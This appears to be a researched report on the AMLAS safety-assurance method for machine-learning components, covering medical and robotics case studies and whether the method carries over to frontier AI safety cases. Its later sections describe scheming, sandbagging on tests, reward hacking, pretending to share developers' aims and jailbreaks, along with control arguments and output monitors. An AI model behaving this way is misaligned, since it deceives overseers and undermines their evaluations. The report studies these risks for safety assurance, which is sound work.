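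"Safer" here depends on the team's own list of unsafe scenarios, so a dangerous choice missing from it would carry no penalty. When York's article came out, the team was still working on the deployment stage. Paterson and colleagues report that scoping and requirements were a significant challenge because sepsis and its treatment are so uncertain, and clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work on them together.

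The prostate-cancer tool is the only one of the four that the AMLAS authors describe as in clinical use. Jia, Verrill and colleagues studied it in an NHS hospital in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (2025). The team again included Jia and Habli, along with staff from Oxford and from Paige, which makes the tool. The tool examines digital slides of prostate tissue, flags possible cancer, marks the suspicious areas and suggests a grade. A pathologist makes the final diagnosis.

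The team mapped how slides and results move through the hospital, then asked what would happen at each step if the output were missing, unwanted, late or wrong. They found eight hazards. The tool can miss cancer on a slide or report cancer that is not there. It can correctly report cancer but point to a benign spot, mark too little tissue, mark too much, or mark only the wrong tissue. Its grade can differ from the pathologist's, and its output can arrive late.

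Jia and colleagues compared each hazard with the analysis from the tool's development. They rate the under-marked tissue as a minor risk and describe it as a more refined definition of a hazard, which is a weaker claim than the 2025 AMLAS paper makes when it presents the hazard as unforeseen.

A clearer gain was an extra safeguard against mixing up patients. The hospital did not want Paige's software to receive patients' identities, so its systems remove them before sending the slides and reconnect the results afterwards. A mistake in this process could show a pathologist another patient's result, so the pathologist opens the results through a link unique to each patient. A manufacturer would have trouble predicting this kind of problem because it depends on how a particular hospital arranges its software.

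Regulators had approved parts of the tool before this study, so the study cannot show whether AMLAS's stages for data, learning and verification lead to better models. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, a clinical trial of the tool, covers 1,613 cases at three NHS sites, 1,049 of them with AI assistance. It can help to show what the AI adds to a pathologist's work, but not whether the safety case improved the tool.

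Paterson and colleagues claim only that the published studies show "some evidence of applicability", mostly for supervised learning. They expect qualitative insights from their own further case studies. In their account of the evidence, they cite no accident data and no comparison of teams that did and did not use AMLAS.

### What two manufacturers said

Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, asked two health-technology manufacturers how AMLAS compared with their existing practice. One makes a system that acts as a second reader of mammograms. The other predicts which patients are at greatest risk of needing unplanned care, so that its staff can coach them. The researchers held three one-hour online workshops with each manufacturer.

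Both manufacturers accepted starting from the safety of the whole system, and both were confident they could produce what stage 1 requires. But in practice they mostly inferred safety from performance. The mammogram company tracked measures such as its cancer detection rate, and said it was difficult to separate better performance from better safety. The other company wanted no missed cases among extreme events such as deaths, and an "area under the curve" above 0.80. The area under the curve is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who will need care above a random patient who will not. At 0.80, the model ranks one such pair in five the wrong way round, and the figure does not show whether the errors fall on patients who could die or on those with minor problems. Laher and colleagues wanted manufacturers to link each metric explicitly to a safety requirement for the wider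 system.

One of the companies warned that extra data for independent verification might be hard to find and that engineers could see safety work as a distraction from their main job. It suggested logging only changes to the steps that most affect the model. The reviewers concluded that software should keep most of the logs. They also wanted the guidance to state where clinicians should take part, and suggested an explicit check for unfair performance across groups of patients.

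Their main criticism of AMLAS was that it stopped at deployment. They thought that monitoring and later changes to the model needed their own stages, and that the hospital should share responsibility with the manufacturer. The 2025 version of AMLAS covers monitoring in more detail, but it does so within stage 6 and does not present this as a response to the review.

The review is useful because the manufacturers had products in use or ready for use, and knew what their engineers would accept. But neither company applied AMLAS to a product for the study, so their confidence in it was a prediction. The questions may also have encouraged agreement: one quoted the guidance on verification and asked whether the company thought it a sensible approach. The review was not independent of York either. The York programme that produced AMLAS funded it, Habli was a co-author, and Laher was affiliated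 with York as well as working at NHS Digital. Staff from two health-technology companies, Kheiron Medical Technologies and Health Navigator, were also authors. These ties make the review's approval of AMLAS less persuasive than its criticisms.

### Uptake in guidance, standards and industry

An official body might cite AMLAS, map it against its own guidance, recommend it or require it, but only a requirement would oblige a manufacturer to follow it.

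A working group of the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a UK-based professional network, matched the objectives of each AMLAS stage to its own safety objectives for autonomous systems. It called AMLAS a good comparator but left out the argument patterns, which are central to the method, because it did not want to dictate the form of a safety argument. The same document makes similar comparisons with other frameworks, including the OECD's principles on AI. The group was mainly checking its own list for gaps, so the comparison suggests that it took AMLAS seriously, but it isn't a recommendation to use the method.

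AMLAS seems to have come closest to official use in healthcare. Laher and colleagues recommended supplementary guidance for the sector, and Paterson and colleagues cite guidance of that kind on NHS Digital's website. English standards already require manufacturers of health IT systems, and the organisations that deploy them, to produce a clinical safety case. Laher and colleagues consider an AMLAS safety case compatible with those standards. A manufacturer could therefore use AMLAS to help meet a legal or contractual duty to produce a safety case, although the duty, as Laher and colleagues describe it, does not require a particular method.

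Paterson and colleagues also say that AMLAS has supported guidance in defence and the car industry, pointing to a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and to ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles. They do not explain what either document took from AMLAS, so "supported" could mean anything from a citation to a substantial influence on the text. They name no regulator or standard that requires the method.

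There is even less evidence from industry. Craft Prospect worked through AMLAS with two of its authors in the wildfire project, but this does not show that the company adopted it for routine use. In the wildfire paper, Hawkins and colleagues report that people had downloaded the guidance more than 1,000 times by 2023. This is the developers' own count, and it does not show how many of those people built a safety case.

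## Whether AMLAS carries over to frontier AI

Each component in those case studies performs a narrow task. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, often inside products that the models' developers have never seen. Paterson and colleagues say in a footnote that such models are not their main focus, but they do not argue that the method would fail on them.

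Several of the same researchers had already made AMLAS part of a broader scheme. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* and call it balanced, integrated and grounded. According to the University of York's *The BIG Argument*, it combines AMLAS with two other York methods, one for ethics and one for autonomous systems in complex environments, and supports the safe deployment of frontier models. AMLAS presumably supplies the argument about the learned component, since that is what it covers. York's claim about frontier models is about the combination, so it does not establish whether the six stages of AMLAS work on a language model.

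Picardi is not an author of the BIG paper or of a 2026 critique of frontier safety cases that Habli co-wrote, so neither is evidence of her view. Her Fujitsu papers are about language models, but they deal with spotting unusual behaviour and placing safety filters.

### An adaptation to reinforcement learning

York researchers have already extended AMLAS once, to cover reinforcement learning, in which a model (called an agent) learns by acting and receiving rewards. A team can collect and inspect an image classifier's pictures before training, but it has no finished data set to check before training an agent, because what the agent observes next depends on what it has just done. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* therefore replaces the three data sets of stage 3 with three plans.

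The training plan covers the choice of simulator, how each practice run starts and ends, and what the team records. The internal test plan explains how developers evaluate their candidates. An independent team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers. The four data properties now apply mostly to the simulator, which must reproduce real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating environment (completeness) and give the agent inputs like those it will receive in use (relevance). For balance, the training plan must ensure that the agent explores widely and revisits some situations.

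The researchers tried this on a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle with enough energy for 250 timesteps. It had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or lingering in any of eight unsafe zones. The verification team ran 500 random missions and another 250 that began close to the obstacle. It also used 5,000 runs to estimate a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle, which software then checked against the requirements:

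| Requirement | Developers' tests | Random missions | Starts near obstacle | Probabilistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spend at most 20 timesteps in unsafe zones | 15.94 on average | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average | 17.52 on average |
| Hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

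The vehicle missed two of the three targets when it started near the obstacle, and the researchers advised going back to stage 3. Random missions alone would not have revealed the problem, which is a good reason to give an independent team its own plan.

The passes are weaker evidence than they appear, though. With 500 missions, the margin of error on 60.8% is about four percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The limit on unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the team compared it with an average. For example, two missions that spend 5 and 26 timesteps in unsafe zones average 15.5, even though the second breaks the limit.

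The formulas in the formal check also mistakenly swap two states. The paper defines state 2 as a collision and state 3 as reaching the goal, so as printed the formulas require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that the team checked the right properties. Still, AMLAS calls for a justification that each formal property captures the safety requirement, and a reviewer checking that justification should notice the swap.

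Most of the method still applied after the change because the vehicle still had one task, a known environment and numerical limits. Stage 2 became simpler because the agent controlled the whole vehicle, so the vehicle's safety requirements could serve directly as the agent's. The main new worry was reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something nobody wanted, such as always driving in reverse. Frontier models can also hack their rewards, but they don't have a single task or a known environment.

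### How frontier developers argue for safety

People working on frontier AI took the safety case from the same industries as York did, but used it for a different question. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) asked how a developer could justify the claim that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The developer would estimate the probability of a catastrophe over a fixed period of deployment and compare it with a threshold, such as 0.1%.

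They proposed six steps. Developers first describe the setting and everything they want to deploy in it, including the models, other software and people. They list outcomes that must not happen, such as a model's weights leaving the company's servers. They justify their assumptions about the setting, for instance that customers will follow the terms of service. They then divide the whole into subsystems, assess what each could do alone, and then assess what several could do together.

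For each subsystem, developers might argue that it cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting (inability), that it cannot cause one under the safeguards in place (control), or that it could cause one but reliably behaves well (trustworthiness). Eventually they might defer to AI advisers that have earned trust. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these arguments in that order as models became more powerful. None of their example arguments got full marks on all three of practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems.

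In August 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) thought capability tests were enough for the models of the time, because they lacked the abilities needed for risks like an irreversible loss of human control. Those models were much weaker than today's, and AISI was already planning to sketch safety cases for more advanced ones. Its researchers later published several sketches and templates, some of which build directly on Clymer and colleagues' categories.

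Google DeepMind published a safety case of the inability kind in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The risk was scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind's argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth on a par with the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of its own circumstances.
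2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in this argument, as they report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They challenge the first premise with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any stealth. DeepMind had supported the premise by claiming that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The outage is a counterexample to that claim, but it was an accident, so it does not show how a scheming model would fare. The reviewers' other example, Knight Capital's trading loss of more than $460 million in 2012, is less convincing because it falls short of their own $1 billion threshold for severe financial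 harm.

The second premise depends on tests, which the reviewers thought gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini does badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the relevant abilities in deployment. They judged the document by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had published it as research.

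### Does the argument start too late?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, have a more basic objection to the frontier approach. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that testing is only part of the evidence. In their view, frontier safety cases rely mostly on the developer finding nothing wrong at the end of development. They want developers to consider hazards before training and to justify their choices of training data, later training and even model architecture, since some designs make a model's reasoning harder to read.

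This criticism fits Clymer and colleagues fairly well, because they say they focus on deployment decisions. But they also say developers could adapt the framework to decisions about further training, and they want auditors to keep checking a safety case after deployment and withdraw approval if it fails. AISI's definition of a safety case covers training as well as deployment. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that later AISI work includes development steps, though they find the discussion thin. So work on frontier safety cases does neglect stages other than deployment, but less than their aircraft comparison might suggest.

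A more serious reply is that AI developers understand the effects of their choices much less well than aircraft designers do. An aircraft designer can calculate how a thicker spar changes the load a wing will bear, but nobody can predict with similar precision how a change in training data will alter a language model's behaviour. A record of careful choices is therefore weaker evidence for a language model, and its safety case has to rely more on tests.

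Developers should still include the record. A developer that removed weapons-related text before training has a reason, apart from any test result, to expect the model to know less about weapons. Barrett and colleagues, who work outside York, also concluded that tests of the finished model are not enough without evidence about the process and the organisation behind it.

York's approach has its own difficulty because it starts from hazards, and nobody has a settled list of them for a general-purpose model. Feakins and colleagues concede that it is unclear which hazardous events developers should include. They ask, for instance, whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who should decide. They propose that developers keep a log of hazards, and that regulators, users and developers agree on how much risk to tolerate. Such a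 log can grow, as it did when the prostate-cancer team studied its tool in a hospital. But being able to extend the list does not show that it is long enough, and people will use a general-purpose model in ways that nobody logged.

Severity is also a problem. Safety engineers combine the probability of a harm with its severity, but Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe looks infinite, which would make the risk infinite at any probability above zero. They turn to the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer may stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the loss is infinite, no precaution costs too much, so the principle helps only after somebody has put a finite value on the loss.

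Their own worked example is an outline whose top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument covers two hazardous events, one in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims and one in which it helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each event has branches for development, deployment and the period after deployment. The evidence comes from published research on various systems, so the example shows what such an argument might look like but doesn't argue that any particular model is safe.

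Other critics doubt that developers should argue for safety at all. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* describes a split among experts, since writing a safety case forces researchers to state their assumptions but may also encourage them to reason towards the answer they want. Ryan Greenblatt, whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, wants developers to publish risk reports instead. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers consider a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But the DeepMind review is some evidence for risk cases, since its reviewers found that writing three counter-cases exposed weaknesses in the argument.

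Outside review already happens, though reviewers' access varies. The evaluation group METR reviewed risk reports from Anthropic in October 2025 and March 2026. Barrett and colleagues had only limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft. They recommend that developers give trusted reviewers controlled access to confidential evidence.

### The six stages applied to a general-purpose model

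The developer of a general-purpose model has no fixed system, operating environment or allocated safety requirements to start from, because customers keep building the model into new systems. It cannot describe every future use, but it can avoid gaps in describing its own internal deployment, such as those Barrett and colleagues found in DeepMind's safety case. They could not tell whether the case covered the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

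Allocating a numerical requirement is harder still. If a model answers a billion requests during the deployment period, each with the same independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, the total probability is roughly 10⁹ × p. To meet the 0.1% threshold, p has to be below about 10⁻¹². Testers who see no failures in n random trials can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/n, so they would need about three trillion trials without a failure. By the same rule, about 60 independent frames without a miss would be enough for the stop-sign detector's target of 95% of frames. Real requests are not independent, and safeguards can reduce what the model itself must achieve, but random testing could not establish a limit anywhere near this low.

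Inability arguments use proxy tasks in place of the measurable requirements of stage 2. A red team, whose members play the attacker, works out how someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe and designs tasks that a model would have to be able to do first. The team then has to show that failing the tasks rules out the harm. AMLAS users face the same problem when they translate a limit on missed stop signs into a score for average precision. Robustness is harder to carry over. Engineers can list four levels of fog, but nobody can list every way to word a request, and users may together put far more effort than the testers into finding jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safety training.

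Stage 3 transfers least well. Data can be complete or balanced only in relation to a task, but developers train a general-purpose model on a vast body of text with no single task in mind. While the stop-sign team worries about having too few images of heavy rain, a frontier developer may also worry about having too much of some material, such as text on making weapons. A requirement to leave material out is still a data requirement that a team could check, but AMLAS's four properties were not written for such requirements. For reinforcement learning, the three plans from the vehicle study are probably a better template than the original data sets.

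The stage 4 development log needs little change. A frontier developer can record what it filtered from the data, how it altered the rewards and why it chose one version of a model over another, and an assessor could use this to judge the process that Barrett and colleagues found undocumented. It is less clear what the log should show, because a better stop-sign detector is usually safer, but an inability argument gets weaker as the model improves. For example, DeepMind's argument relies on the model having too little situational awareness, which developers want their products to have.

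Independent verification also transfers, but it guards only against developers who tune the model to the test. A capable language model, unlike a stop-sign detector, might recognise a test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Hiding the questions from its developers would not prevent this. Barrett and colleagues complain that DeepMind offered no proof that it had not happened. Clymer and colleagues recommend training the model on demonstrations of the dangerous task. If the model still fails, testers have strong evidence that it cannot do the task, at least by the methods in the demonstrations. Formal proof is unlikely to supply the missing assurance, because it is already difficult for much smaller networks.

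The deployment stage has close counterparts in frontier AI. A log of deployment assumptions could include the assumption that customers follow the terms of service, and a review could check whether they do. Barrett and colleagues want a safety case to specify what behaviour would make it invalid, which helps in deciding when to repeat the work. Monitoring individual outputs is harder. A car can compare a detected sign with its GPS position, but a long piece of code or advice often has no such simple check, and people may not have time to read everything a model produces.

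AMLAS may be more useful for a smaller part of the system. Clymer and colleagues give one example of a subsystem that consists of an AI agent and a classifier that monitors its outputs. If the classifier is a conventional one trained on labelled examples of dangerous and harmless text, it has a single task, measurable errors and a data set that a team can inspect. Its developers could follow all six stages and use the missed detections they found in the argument about the larger system. They would have to add something for deliberate attacks, because attackers, unlike hazards such as fog, change their tactics as the detector improves.
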